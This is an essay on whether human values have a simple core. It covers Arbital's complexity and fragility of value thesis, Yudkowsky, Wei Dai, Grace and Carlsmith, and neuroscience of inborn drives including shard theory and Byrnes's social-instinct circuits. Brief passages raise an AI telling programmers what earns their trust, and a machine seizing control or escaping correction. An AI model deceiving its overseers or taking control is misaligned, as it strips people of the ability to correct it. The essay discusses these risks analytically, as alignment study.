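If evolution were replayed, care for young and some form of reciprocity would be the parts of human kindness most likely to reappear. Parental care has evolved many times, even, as Darwin noted, in some earwigs and spiders, and any animals that meet repeatedly and can recognise each other can benefit from returning favours. Neither trait would necessarily take a human form. Worker honeybees, for example, raise thousands of sisters but force their brothers out of the hive.

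Concern for strangers is harder to predict. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* cites food sharing between bonobo groups as evidence against the view that only humans are generous to strangers. The sharing does show that apes need not be hostile to outsiders. But the two groups at Kokolopori spent a fifth of their time together, and Science News reports that bonobos cooperated most with members of the other group who were also cooperative within their own. Neighbours who meet for weeks at a time may become partners, but someone who sends money to a distant country will never meet the recipient, and no known selection pressure directly favours such giving.

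Darwin thought that reasoning would lead people to extend their sympathies from their tribe to a nation of people they had never met, and that only "an artificial barrier" would then stop them from including everyone. He considered kindness to animals one of the latest moral acquisitions. As evidence, he cited the Romans' gladiatorial shows and the Gauchos he met in South America, to most of whom the idea seemed new. But he knew other societies largely through the reports of travellers and colonists, and he overlooked the Buddhists and Jains, who had for more than two thousand years taught people not to harm animals.

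The example of the Indians, Greeks and Chinese supports Darwin's view that sympathy tends to widen when people reason about it, but every such case comes from one species. They all began with human drives, including whatever makes people wince at an injury, so their agreement shows little about where a species without those drives would end up. A bee who reasoned just as well might apply her principles to every hive and conclude that each should get rid of its drones.

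Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be sad but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about anyone unlike themselves. Nobody has data that could support or refute that figure. The closest evidence on Earth is attachment between individuals of different species, which is fairly common. Darwin described a small American monkey at the Zoological Gardens that was terrified of a large baboon in the same enclosure. When the baboon attacked their keeper, the monkey rushed in, screaming and biting, until the man could escape. The keeper was the monkey's friend, and Darwin gives no reason to think it would have done the same for a visitor.

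## The argument that human values have no simple core

Yudkowsky thinks the accidents that shaped human kindness did not leave people with simple values. His complexity-of-value thesis holds that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so they can't be compressed into one simple rule or even a few. Arbital's practical version of the thesis is that nobody could write a short statement of goals that would make a machine do the right thing without consulting people further.

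The thesis is compatible with a short instruction such as "find out what people want and do it", because the machine would still have to get the details from people. Arbital calls such instructions "meta" solutions and excludes them from its claim. The thesis therefore supports value learning, though it also implies that the learner has a lot to learn.

### Frankena's list

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people and cultures value for their own sake. His eighteen entries include health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital offers the list as an intuitive reason to think human values are complex.

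One way to shorten the list is to treat some values as means to others. Freedom, for example, might matter only because it makes people happy. Arbital responds by looking for a better way to produce happiness. A ruler who cared only about happiness and could change very little might well grant people more freedom, since slightly freer people are often slightly happier. But a machine with nearly unlimited power would produce more happiness by filling the world with brains fixed at maximum pleasure, which would have no freedom. Anyone who finds this outcome terrible must value something besides happiness.

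The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce all human value to progress in compressing what we sense, as when a scientist finds the law behind untidy data. But a powerful machine could encrypt endless streams of meaningless data so that they looked random, then reveal the keys, making the data compressible. This would be more progress in compression than science has ever made, yet hardly anyone would want it, which counts against his proposal.

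Imagining a world of contented brains works as a test only on people who would reject that world, and some of those who think that only pleasure matters would accept it. Even when the test works, it shows only that one value is not a means to another. Ice is not a kind of steam, yet both follow from the same facts about water molecules. Freedom and happiness could likewise follow from a single principle that nobody has yet formulated.

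Eighteen entries also aren't many. If each had a one-line definition, the whole list would fit on a page. The thesis relies more on Arbital's further claim that, for many entries, no short definition separates the valuable forms from the worthless ones. In Arbital's example, someone explains worthwhile happiness to a machine. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some corrections, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. When its teacher explains that relationships should be with real people, it asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the teacher's answers contains something the machine could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

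This conversation is invented, so it illustrates the complexity of human values but isn't evidence for it. A machine that understood people better might have needed far fewer corrections.

### Why people could work out physics

Arbital contrasts values with truth-finding, whose short core is a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. That core allowed people whose ancestors had evolved to answer questions about fruit and snakes to work out physics later. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of the difference: reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at wrong goals.

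Suppose that two theories of the solar system agree on every past observation but predict different times for the next eclipse. The eclipse will prove at least one of them wrong, whatever anyone thinks. The machine in the village is considering two rules about debts, one that assigns them to the body that incurred them and one that assigns them to the mind. The rules agree about every debt in its records. They disagree once the dead man's copy is running, but then only the villagers' judgment, and not any event, can prove either rule wrong. A machine that acts alone may never ask for that judgment.

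Because of this difference, Arbital recommends suspicion if a machine unexpectedly gives good answers to unfamiliar moral questions, since the machine is more likely to have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. This advice is only as sound as the thesis that human values have no simple core, and someone who always followed it could never count a machine's success as evidence against that thesis.

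The contrast is also less sharp in practice. No program can compute, in general, which hypothesis is simplest, so people have had to approximate the two principles of truth-finding with mathematics, instruments and centuries of argument. And people often extend their values by learning new facts. Someone who wants to stay healthy can decide to avoid asbestos just by learning that it causes cancer, without adopting a new value. A machine that was good at finding facts and had been told that people want to stay healthy would get every such case right. It would still have trouble with the copy, because the villagers could know everything about how the copy works without knowing whether it owes the grain.

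### Three separate claims

Arbital divides its thesis into three claims. The first, intrinsic complexity, is that human values contain many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The second, incompressibility, is that attempts to reduce values to an elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction produces good outcomes by another route. The third, fragility of value, is that strongly optimising a slightly wrong specification loses most of what is valuable. If an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, a machine with only 950 of them might produce none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. The missing 50 bytes might have required that somebody be conscious to enjoy it.

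Human values could be complex without being fragile, in which case a learner could miss many details and do little harm. A telephone directory is complex, but someone who tears out a twentieth of its pages can still look up the rest of the numbers. Something simple can also be fragile, since one wrong digit in a telephone number connects the caller to a stranger.

### The counting argument

Arbital's main reason to expect in advance that human values are incompressible is that most strings of bits have no short description. There are 1,024 ten-bit strings but only 63 programs of five bits or fewer (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32, including the empty program), and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one in 16 of these strings has a program at least five bits shorter than itself. In general, fewer than one string in 2^(k−1) has a program at least k bits shorter than itself.

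Arbital says that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true proportion is far smaller. Ten bytes is 80 bits, so fewer than one string in 2^79, or about one in 600 billion trillion, can be compressed that much. A description of human values that could be compressed to ten bytes would be rarer still.

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every string equally, which makes sense only if human values arose from something like coin tosses. The same argument would imply that the astronomer Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions almost certainly had no short description, since almost all tables of that length have none. Kepler nevertheless found three short laws that account for most of what the tables contain, because a simple process had produced the motions. Deciding whether human values resemble Tycho's tables or a record of coin tosses requires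 knowing something about how those values arose.

Without the counting argument, whether human values have a simple core is an open question again. Values that came from an orderly process could still be far from simple. If a 1,000-byte description of them compressed to 500 bytes, a learner would still have to find 4,000 bits.

### One criterion, many desires

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky describes how he thinks human values arose. He asks why natural selection, which favours only inclusive fitness, didn't produce people who want only that. Such people would eat because they had worked out that starving people don't have children, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets reduced their fitness. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she used more resources than her help was worth, and then kill herself.

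These people are possible in principle. They wouldn't need hunger or curiosity, as long as they knew that eating and investigating lead to more descendants. But they would also need to know much more. Biologists worked out the modern idea of inclusive fitness only in the twentieth century, and much of what they know about reciprocity is even more recent. An animal that tried to maximise its fitness without such knowledge would do badly.

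Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason about the consequences of their actions. In Yudkowsky's example, an animal that eats sugary food in autumn gains fat, which gets it through the winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. The animal doesn't have to understand any of this if the food tastes good, because the taste rewards it immediately, months before the young are born. Selection therefore produced separate rewards for eating, building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances, having sex and many other activities that had usually led to more descendants.

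These rewards were already in place when brains that could plan far ahead evolved. A human engineer might have replaced them with a single goal, but natural selection can't redesign a whole brain at once. It was much easier for planning to serve the existing rewards. People used their intelligence to get more sugar and sex, and eventually invented chocolate and contraceptives. Yudkowsky says that evolution's one goal splintered into "a thousand shards of desire".

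A critic of Yudkowsky suggested that people's many separate desires don't matter much, because they are only ways of reaching the real target, inclusive fitness. The critic compared them to the formula of about 8,000 parts that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used to evaluate positions. Its programmers could have lost all the parts and written new ones, because they knew that the aim was to win. Another participant in the discussion replied that if Deep Blue had loved the parts for their own sake, it would have had no reason to accept wins as a substitute. People likewise love their children and Bach for their own sake, and would not be satisfied with a machine that gave them more descendants instead.

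The essay explains convincingly how a simple criterion can produce creatures with many separate wants, but it does not show how many wants there are. "A thousand" is a figure of speech, and the essay names about a dozen rewards. If the inborn drives are few and the rest of human values follow from them, human values could be split into many wants and still have a fairly short description. It also matters how much information about those drives the genome could hold.

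### How many accidents?

If general principles had forced human values to be as they are, anyone who knew the principles could derive the values, and their description would be short. Accidental values could also have a short description, because some accidents take little information to record. A country's choice of which side of the road to drive on, for example, takes only one bit.

Suppose that thirty accidents shaped human values and that each had two equally likely outcomes. There would be 2^30 possible combinations, more than a billion, so our own values would have been extremely unlikely in advance. Yet thirty bits are enough to record how all the accidents turned out. A full description must also include what each accident changed, and that part may be long or short, so human values could be simple or complex even if they arose by accident.

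An accident can also have large effects without adding much to the description. Living things make nearly all their proteins using the genetic code, which translates each of 64 three-letter sequences into one of twenty amino acids or a signal to stop. Francis Crick suggested in 1968 that the code might be a frozen accident, which could once have been different but became almost impossible to change. Even if every entry were random, recording the whole code would take only 64 × log₂ 21, or about 281 bits.

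The many thousands of words in a language, by contrast, have to be learned separately, since knowing the English word for "dog" doesn't help anyone guess the word for "tree". If values are like a vocabulary, the complexity thesis is right. Filling Arbital's 1,000 bytes would have taken 8,000 independent accidents, each with two equally likely outcomes and each still making a separate difference to what people value. The accidents that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, such as the origin of wincing at another's pain, are few and have wide effects, so they resemble the genetic code more than a vocabulary. Customs may be a better source of independent accidents, since punishment can keep almost any rule in place. But then much of the complexity would lie in acquired values that differ from one village to the next, not in anything all humans share.

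The role of accident in human values is a much better argument against a machine deriving them by pure reasoning than against it learning them from observation. If those values depended on thirty accidents, each equally likely to have gone either way, a machine that knew only general principles would have less than one chance in a billion of guessing them all. A machine that could observe people might settle them with thirty well-chosen observations. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that human values "do not emerge in all possible minds", using boredom as an example. Any intelligent agent has some reason to try new things, because it might find something better. But an agent that expected to live for a million days might explore for the first thousand, then repeat the best thing it had found for the remaining 999,000, and by its own standards it would be missing nothing. Humans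 get bored and want novelty even when there is nothing useful left to discover.

### What reflection might discard

In 2011, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and decision theory, objected that this explanation deals with the wrong values. Evolution may have given people a complicated set of drives, but the values that matter might be the ones they would endorse after reflection, and they might discard most of the complexity as they reflect. Dai argued that nobody had shown human values to be complex, though he did not claim that they are simple.

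Wei Dai had in mind the values that people would hold in reflective equilibrium, the state they reach by adjusting their principles and particular judgments until the two fit together. The idea is best known from the philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls allowed people to set aside judgments they made hesitantly or with little confidence. The process therefore starts with fewer judgments than people actually make and may discard more along the way.

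Wei Dai acknowledged that he felt boredom but couldn't see why he should want to preserve it, and he sometimes wished he felt it less. When he asked himself why a future without boredom seemed unattractive, he found that he disliked anything that looked too easy. He suspected that this dislike came from wanting to be seen as someone who enjoys a challenge, and he did not want to base his values on that.

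One participant replied that simplicity needs positive evidence, because few possible sets of values are simple and a brain contains a huge amount of information. In this view, expecting that information to sum to a simple goal is like expecting all the air in a room to gather in one corner. This has the same weakness as the earlier counting argument, since air molecules move at random, whereas people who reflect on their values often look for general principles on purpose. Another participant pointed out that much of mathematics is simple, and that someone would have to show that minds are not simple in the same way. Still, the first participant was right that the possibility of discarding complexity is no evidence that people would do so.

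A second reply was that people resist losing some of their values. A father who loves his daughter will not willingly adopt a way of thinking that would end that love, so it is likely to survive his reflection. Someone objected that people also resist losing their beliefs, and that this resistance is no reason to keep them. The objection concerns whether the father ought to keep his love. The reply is still plausible as a prediction about what he will do, and it also applies to friendship and the wish for varied experience. It applies less well to boredom as Wei Dai described it, since he was willing to give it up.

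People may also reflect differently. Someone who values complexity might start by protecting his existing values, while someone convinced that morality must be simple might start by questioning hers. Both could reason carefully and still keep very different amounts of what they started with. Wei Dai thought this was quite likely. If so, the values people endorse after reflection might have a simple core for some and not for others, and a value learner couldn't generalize from one person to everyone.

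Even people who end up with a single principle may have more to specify than they expect. If only happiness matters, they still have to decide whether to count the total or the average. A hundred people with a happiness of 6 each have more total happiness than ten people with a happiness of 10 each (600 versus 100), but their average is lower. The principle also leaves open whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, and whether a program becomes happier when it stores a larger number under "pleasure". Wei Dai answered that these difficulties affect every set of values. They make it hard to write any goal down exactly, but they don't show that human values are more complex than those of a machine that maximises pleasure.

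### Leaving something out

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* describes three ways in which a learner that recovered almost all of human values but missed one could ruin the future. A mind that understood everything except boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that understood which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real, might give itself the sensation of finding love or making discoveries without doing either. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries in a universe with nobody to enjoy them. He adds that some omissions would be less serious, but that more than one would be this bad.

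How much harm it does to leave out a value depends on how values combine. Suppose a machine has ten units of effort to divide between happiness and freedom, but its instructions mention only happiness, so it puts all ten there. If the true value of the result is the product of the two amounts, an even split would be worth 5 × 5 = 25, while the machine's choice is worth 10 × 0 = 0. If the true value is the sum of their square roots, an even split would be worth 4.47 and the machine's choice 3.16, or 71 per cent as much. If the true value is the sum of the two amounts, both choices are worth 10 and nothing is lost.

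Consciousness seems to work like a factor in a product, since without it nobody benefits from the other values. This is less plausible for adventure or a good reputation. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would matter most, and says that humans might want to befriend aliens who had evolved only these. The list is surprisingly short for someone who thinks values are complex, though he also says that boredom is subtle. For example, people don't get bored with breathing.

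The loss also depends on how powerful the machine is. If happiness and freedom multiply, a machine that could move only one unit away from an even split would reduce the value from 25 to 24. Carlsmith describes a general version of this argument, known as extremal Goodhart after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people aim at it. Most ordinary options may score similarly on a slightly wrong goal and the right one, but a very powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, where the scores may diverge. The option that scores highest on the wrong goal may then be no better, by the right one, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing. Carlsmith says this falls short of a proof, because someone still has to explain when and why the scores diverge.

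Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, raised several doubts about this argument in 2019. In the usual examples, a person writes down what is valuable and forgets something as basic as consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learned from many photographs might get faces slightly wrong, but it wouldn't usually leave out the nostrils. By the same reasoning, a machine that learned values from examples might get many details slightly wrong without missing a whole value.

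The researcher John Wentworth replied that "slightly wrong" has no meaning until someone says how to measure the difference. Two descriptions of value that are almost the same by a machine's measure might be very different to a person. When researchers adjust an image to activate part of a vision system as strongly as possible, they often get noise that no person would recognise. This supports Wentworth's point about extreme cases, but Grace could still be right about typical ones. A machine would have less need of a perfect description if it kept to the sort of outcomes it had seen people approve of than if it searched for the best outcome imaginable.

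Grace also questioned the assumption that a machine takes over suddenly and then keeps its first set of values forever. If people can go on correcting machines, the outcome depends on whether the corrections keep pace with the machines' growing influence. Companies and governments already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure restrain them to some extent. Her point shows that the harm from an error depends on how long the error lasts as well as on how fragile values are, but it doesn't show that values are robust.

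*Value is Fragile* claims that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing of worth. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* disputes two assumptions behind such claims: that joy is very rare among possible minds, and that how a mind was selected or trained tells us nothing about what it will later value. The second objection has some force, because evolved animals that live together would face similar problems of sharing and trust, but it is harder to apply to a machine with a very different history.

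Carlsmith separates fragility from the claim that a machine would try to seize control. If seizing control were easy enough, a machine might do it even if a world run by humans would give it 99 per cent of what it wanted. If the attempt were risky, fragility would matter more, because a machine would have more reason to take the risk if it expected humans to create a future it considered worthless.

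Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of one perfect experience, or with pleasant illusions, two futures that Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless. People who want to maximise happiness agree with those who want to minimise suffering about most everyday decisions, but with unlimited power the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines near San Francisco that share a track for many stops and then head to opposite ends of the map.

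If any small difference in values were enough to ruin the future, each person would have to regard almost everyone else's ideal future as worthless, and perhaps even the one she would have chosen ten years ago. Carlsmith instead thinks that a great many people would create something far better than a universe of paperclips. One possible explanation is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough, though he notes that nobody has shown this. The other is that slightly wrong values can still produce a good future, in which case a learner might not have to recover human values exactly.

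## Whether a few inborn drives generate many values

A few inborn drives might produce everything an adult cares about, just as a short program can produce the digits of π. Frankena's eighteen goods and the villagers' judgments about grain, arms and brothers are acquired values. They could be as complicated as Arbital claims even if the process that generates them has a short description. A learner might then do better to study that process than to record the values one by one.

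Sarma and Hay propose a generator of this kind, informally dividing human values into three parts: the values people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. A value learner has to start with a rough guess about what motivates people, and they think the mammalian values would be a good one. If that guess cut the possible explanations of a villager's behaviour from a million to a thousand, the learner could identify the right one with ten well-chosen yes-or-no observations instead of twenty.

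They also hope that people's underlying values will be easier to reconcile than the positions people argue for. In their example, one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second noodles, Thai food would please both. But a taste for noodles is itself acquired, so the example doesn't trace the friends' preferences to a drive that all mammals share.

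### Panksepp's seven systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp looked for such a list in the older parts of the brain. He and Lucy Biven described seven emotional systems that all mammals share, and wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. The table is based on Sarma and Hay's summary.

| System | What it drives | Main brain regions |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring, and looking for what the other systems require | Dopamine pathways around the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
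| RAGE | Attacking a particular threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
| FEAR | Freezing, then fleeing | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
| LUST | Courtship and mating | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
| CARE | Tenderness, above all towards offspring | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Distress at separation from others | Periaqueductal grey, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
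| PLAY | Mock fighting and other light-hearted contact | Midline thalamus, though less is known |

Most of these regions lie beneath the cortex, the outer layer that is so large in humans, and they have a similar layout in rats, cats and people. Brain stimulation gives more direct evidence. Starting in the 1920s, the physiologist Walter Hess put electrodes into cats' brains and found that a weak current in parts of the hypothalamus made a calm cat hiss and strike. In 2011, Dayu Lin and her colleagues used light to activate neurons in one small part of the hypothalamus in male mice, which then attacked females and even an inflated glove. In 2014, Zheng Wu and others found cells with nearly the opposite effect. Virgin male mice often attack pups, but when the researchers activated these cells, the mice groomed the pups.

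Animals also treat some of these states as good or bad. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered in 1954 that rats will press a lever to stimulate certain sites in their own brains, and researchers later found other sites where animals will work to switch the current off. Panksepp and his colleagues removed the cortex of newborn rats, and the rats still played when they were older.

These experiments are strong evidence that mammals have inborn circuits that produce whole patterns of behaviour and the motivation for them. They don't show that there are exactly seven such circuits. Panksepp put hunger and disgust in other categories, so even he did not offer the seven as a full list of drives. Joseph LeDoux, who studied how rats respond to threats, argues that a circuit can make an animal freeze without producing a conscious feeling of fear. If he is right, a learner can use the circuits to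 predict what people will do, but should be more careful about inferring what they feel.

Rage, one of the seven systems, is mostly unpleasant, but Sarma and Hay note that it can bring triumph or glory when the animal wins. If a machine only uses the seven systems as assumptions about people, including rage will help it understand the injured man's brother. But Sarma and Hay also imagine an AI whose own motives begin with a mammalian core, and that core would include a readiness to attack. They don't explain how designers could keep care and leave rage out.

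Most of the complexity may lie in the other two parts of their scheme, cognition and culture. Rats have all seven systems but no views about justice, so the differences between human values and a rat's must come mainly from those two parts. The Machiguenga and the Lamalera share both the seven systems and human cognition, yet the Lamalera offered twice as much in the ultimatum game. Sarma and Hay suggest that a machine could acquire the cultural part by studying the world's literature and films. It would then be learning values from evidence, and the mammalian core would only have given it a head start.

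### How much a genome can hold

The genome limits how much information the inborn part of human values can contain. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so takes two bits to record. That makes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 million bytes, for everything people inherit through their DNA, including their anatomy.

The genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. An adult human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or about 16,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome must therefore encode rules for growing and adjusting connections, while experience and chance determine the rest.

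But a limit of 775 million bytes is too high to show that the core is simple. At 3,000 characters a page, that much text would fill about 258,000 pages. If only a thousandth of it concerned motivation, that part would fill 258 pages. Arbital's imaginary description of worthwhile happiness, at 1,000 bytes, would fill a third of a page. So inborn drives could be far more complicated than any rule a philosopher has proposed and still fit easily in the genome.

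The limit also leaves out the egg cell, with its working chemistry, and the womb. DNA can't build anything without them, and they play the role that a programming language plays for a program. The limit doesn't cover anything people learn, either. Kristin Koch and her colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about ten million bits per second, which would match the whole genome in a little over ten minutes. Most of that data is repetitive and has nothing to do with values, but it accumulates over years of childhood.

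### Concepts the genome cannot find

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the genome faces a further obstacle. Even if fear of death helps people survive, genes can't wire the brain to produce fear whenever a person thinks about death, because nobody is born with the concept of death. Each child forms it from experience, as a pattern among billions of neurons, and no gene can specify in advance where that pattern will be. Engineers have the same difficulty with artificial neural networks. They may be confident that a network will learn what a tree is, but before training they can't write a program that will find the concept inside it.

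Turner inferred that the genome can't specify circuits that directly detect thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status. It can specify circuits that use signals arriving at predictable places, such as those from the eyes, skin and stomach. For instance, a simple circuit attached to the visual pathway could respond to a baby's face. In people blind from birth, the brain uses the visual areas for other purposes, so their concept of a person probably develops in an unusual place. If caring about others depended on an inborn circuit that checked the usual place, blind people should lack some of that concern, but they don't.

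Natural selection has found at least one way around the obstacle. Newly hatched goslings follow the first large moving thing they see, which is normally their mother. A crude detector works at that moment because there are few alternatives, and the gosling then learns what its mother looks like in detail. The genome doesn't have to locate the finished concept of the mother in the gosling's brain, because the detector helped start the learning that formed it. Brains also evolved from simpler ones that already regulated hunger, temperature and arousal, so new circuits could use those bodily signals too. Turner put the chance that the genome directly detects several interesting kinds of thought at only about 3 per cent. That looks too low if it includes indirect methods like the one in goslings, but his argument against the genome wiring a fear to the abstract idea of death remains strong.

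### From a smile to a value

Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope built a theory of human values on this argument. In shard theory, the genome supplies crude reward circuits and a brain that learns mostly from scratch. A reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before it, in the situation where they occurred. This produces "shards", which are learned influences on behaviour that certain situations activate. A person's values are a collection of these shards, which can compete, and no single shard has to represent everything she wants.

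The neighbour who takes food to the dying man at night might have acquired that value as follows. When she is two, her baby brother cries, and she happens to put some bread in his hand. He stops crying and smiles. Inborn circuits can respond to the sound of crying and the sight of a smile, so she receives a reward. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that came before the reward, including that her brother is hungry and that she could give him bread.

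Suppose the strength of this tendency starts at 0 and each reward moves it a fifth of the way towards 1. After one reward it is 0.2, after two it is 0.36, and after ten it is 0.89. By then, the thought of a hungry brother is enough to make her look for bread. When she learns to plan, she saves some of her supper for him before he cries. As she meets other hungry people, the tendency extends to feeding them too. At forty she wants her neighbour to be fed, and a pill that gave her the same satisfaction would not be a substitute, because she learned to pursue feeding people.

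This explains how a few simple rewards could produce a value as specific as hers, and it shows how much the result depends on her life. If she had been an only child, or if her brother had thrown the bread away, the same circuits might have produced a different value. If the rewards stopped, the simple learning rule would weaken the tendency again, from 0.89 to 0.29 after five unrewarded gifts. Shard theorists reply that an adult's values affect which experiences she seeks, so she may avoid whatever would train them away. But the neighbour can't avoid losing this reward, because the dying man will soon be unable to smile at her.

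### Are values heritable?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that shard theory leaves too much to learning. If people start with the same few crude rewards and get the rest of their values from experience, genetic differences should have little to do with differences in adult values. Miller cited many studies that found otherwise.

Most of the studies compared twins. Identical twins share all their genetic variants and fraternal twins share half on average, so greater similarity between identical twins suggests genetic influence. Suppose identical twins' political views correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4, close to the figure Miller reported for political values. Shared upbringing would account for another 0.1 of the variation, and separate experiences and measurement error for the remaining 0.5.

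Miller cited a 2015 survey of 17,804 human traits that found an average heritability of 0.49 and very little effect of shared upbringing on most of them. He listed evidence that religiosity, moral intuitions, attitudes to dishonesty and vegetarianism are heritable. He also pointed out that genetic effects on some traits grow with age. Heritability estimates for intelligence, for example, rise from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood.

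The exact heritability figures are uncertain. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* reports that twin studies attribute at least half the variation in most traits to genes, whereas studies that look for the genes themselves have usually accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, warns against treating heritability as a fixed biological quantity that only needs more accurate measurement. A heritable trait can still change a great deal. *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation in our genes* (2021) points out that average height in Japan rose by three to four inches in about thirty years after the Second World War.

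Also, heritability measures differences between people, so it reveals little about what they have in common. Genes direct the growth of five fingers on each hand, yet the heritability of finger number is low, because most people with fewer fingers lost them in accidents. Similarly, twin studies within one country can't detect the effect of a culture that all the twins share. So Miller's evidence that family upbringing matters little is compatible with culture mattering a great deal.

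His evidence still makes a strict version of shard theory, with identical drives in everyone, very hard to believe, but it is less of a problem for the idea of a small generator. Genes don't have to encode opinions about taxation to affect them. They could make one person more fearful, more curious or more eager for approval than another, and these differences could lead to different opinions over a lifetime. Turner had already allowed that the genome could influence how different brain regions learn. If people had thirty drives and each could have any of sixteen strengths, recording one person's strengths would take only 120 bits. A learner would need to find those bits for each person but could use the same account of the drives for everyone.

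Miller replied to the argument about inaccessible concepts that the genome has no access to a finished spine or heart either, yet people have both. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because spines develop in much the same way in every embryo, while a concept of death depends on what a child has seen and heard. He also cited evidence that genes affect connections throughout the cortex, which is evidence against a completely blank start. But genetic influence on which regions connect doesn't show that an idea such as honesty is inborn.

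### One circuit for compassion and spite

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to describe the inborn part in enough detail that someone could program it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of a sketch he first published in 2024, he divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts out largely random and builds a person's understanding of the world. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, issues the rewards and contains circuits that the genome specifies.

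The steering part faces Turner's problem, because Byrnes has to explain how an inborn circuit with no concept of an insult can respond to one. An insult and a compliment may differ by one word, and a person can understand the difference only through concepts she has learned. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes starts his answer with the example of spiders. A crude detector in the brainstem reacts to something small that skitters. Other circuits learn which thoughts tend to occur just before that reaction and can then trigger it themselves, which is why a person jumps on hearing that there is a spider behind her.

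Byrnes thinks other crude detectors respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and turn on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person". Through the same kind of learning, the signal can also come on when the person is far away. When it does, attention shifts away from one's own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. Any feeling active in the cortex at that moment probably belongs to the thought of the other person. If a woman's boss looks worried, her learned representation of worry becomes active, and the steering part can treat it as the boss's worry instead of her own. This is a possible mechanism for the self-modelling that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in their account of wincing, though Byrnes's proposal requires only a momentary association, not a full simulation of the boss.

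The steering part then has to turn the other person's feeling into a reward. Byrnes proposes a circuit that combines this feeling with whether the person counts as a friend or an enemy and how much seems to be at stake. Multiplying the three gives a rough version. Suppose friendship runs from −1 for a bitter enemy to 1 for a close friend, stakes from 0 to 1, and the other person's feeling from −1 for misery to 1 for delight. If a friend at 0.5 is miserable and the stakes are 0.4, the result is 0.5 × 0.4 × −1 = −0.2, so his misery is unpleasant to see. If a boss at the same level of friendship is miserable and the stakes are 0.8, the result is −0.4, which is more unpleasant. If an enemy at −0.5 is miserable and the stakes are 0.4, the result is +0.2, so his misery is pleasant to see.

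If Byrnes is right, the same circuit produces compassion when the friendship value is positive and cruelty when it is negative. The injured man's brother might once have been upset to see his neighbour in pain, but after the attack the same circuit would make him enjoy it. Because cruelty would not need a separate drive, a designer could not remove schadenfreude by deleting one, though it might be possible to stop the friendship value from going below zero.

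In *Social drives 1*, published in November 2025, Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward. Seeing a friend happy gives Sympathy Reward, and seeing an enemy suffer gives Schadenfreude Reward. The other two arise when the friend or enemy is thinking about the person who gets the reward, as during eye contact. A friend's pleasure then gives Approval Reward, which makes people want others to like and admire them, while an enemy's displeasure gives Provocation Reward, which makes them want to pick fights. Byrnes argues that much status-seeking and norm-following comes from Approval Reward.

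These rewards can also come from thoughts alone, which would explain the neighbour's visits at night. She imagines the old man's relief and receives Sympathy Reward. She may also imagine how people she admires would regard her, and receive Approval Reward even though none of them will know about the visits. Byrnes thinks a desire fades if it stops predicting reward, so a value like hers lasts because thinking about the man keeps producing reward.

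Sympathy Reward has less attractive effects. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and a person can get relief by helping the friend, but also by looking away, blaming him, or ceasing to see him as a person. Sympathy Reward even gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops them from doing so. If he is right, people's objection to a world of brains fixed at maximum pleasure might come from the same small circuit as their wish to relieve suffering, without a separate inborn value of freedom.

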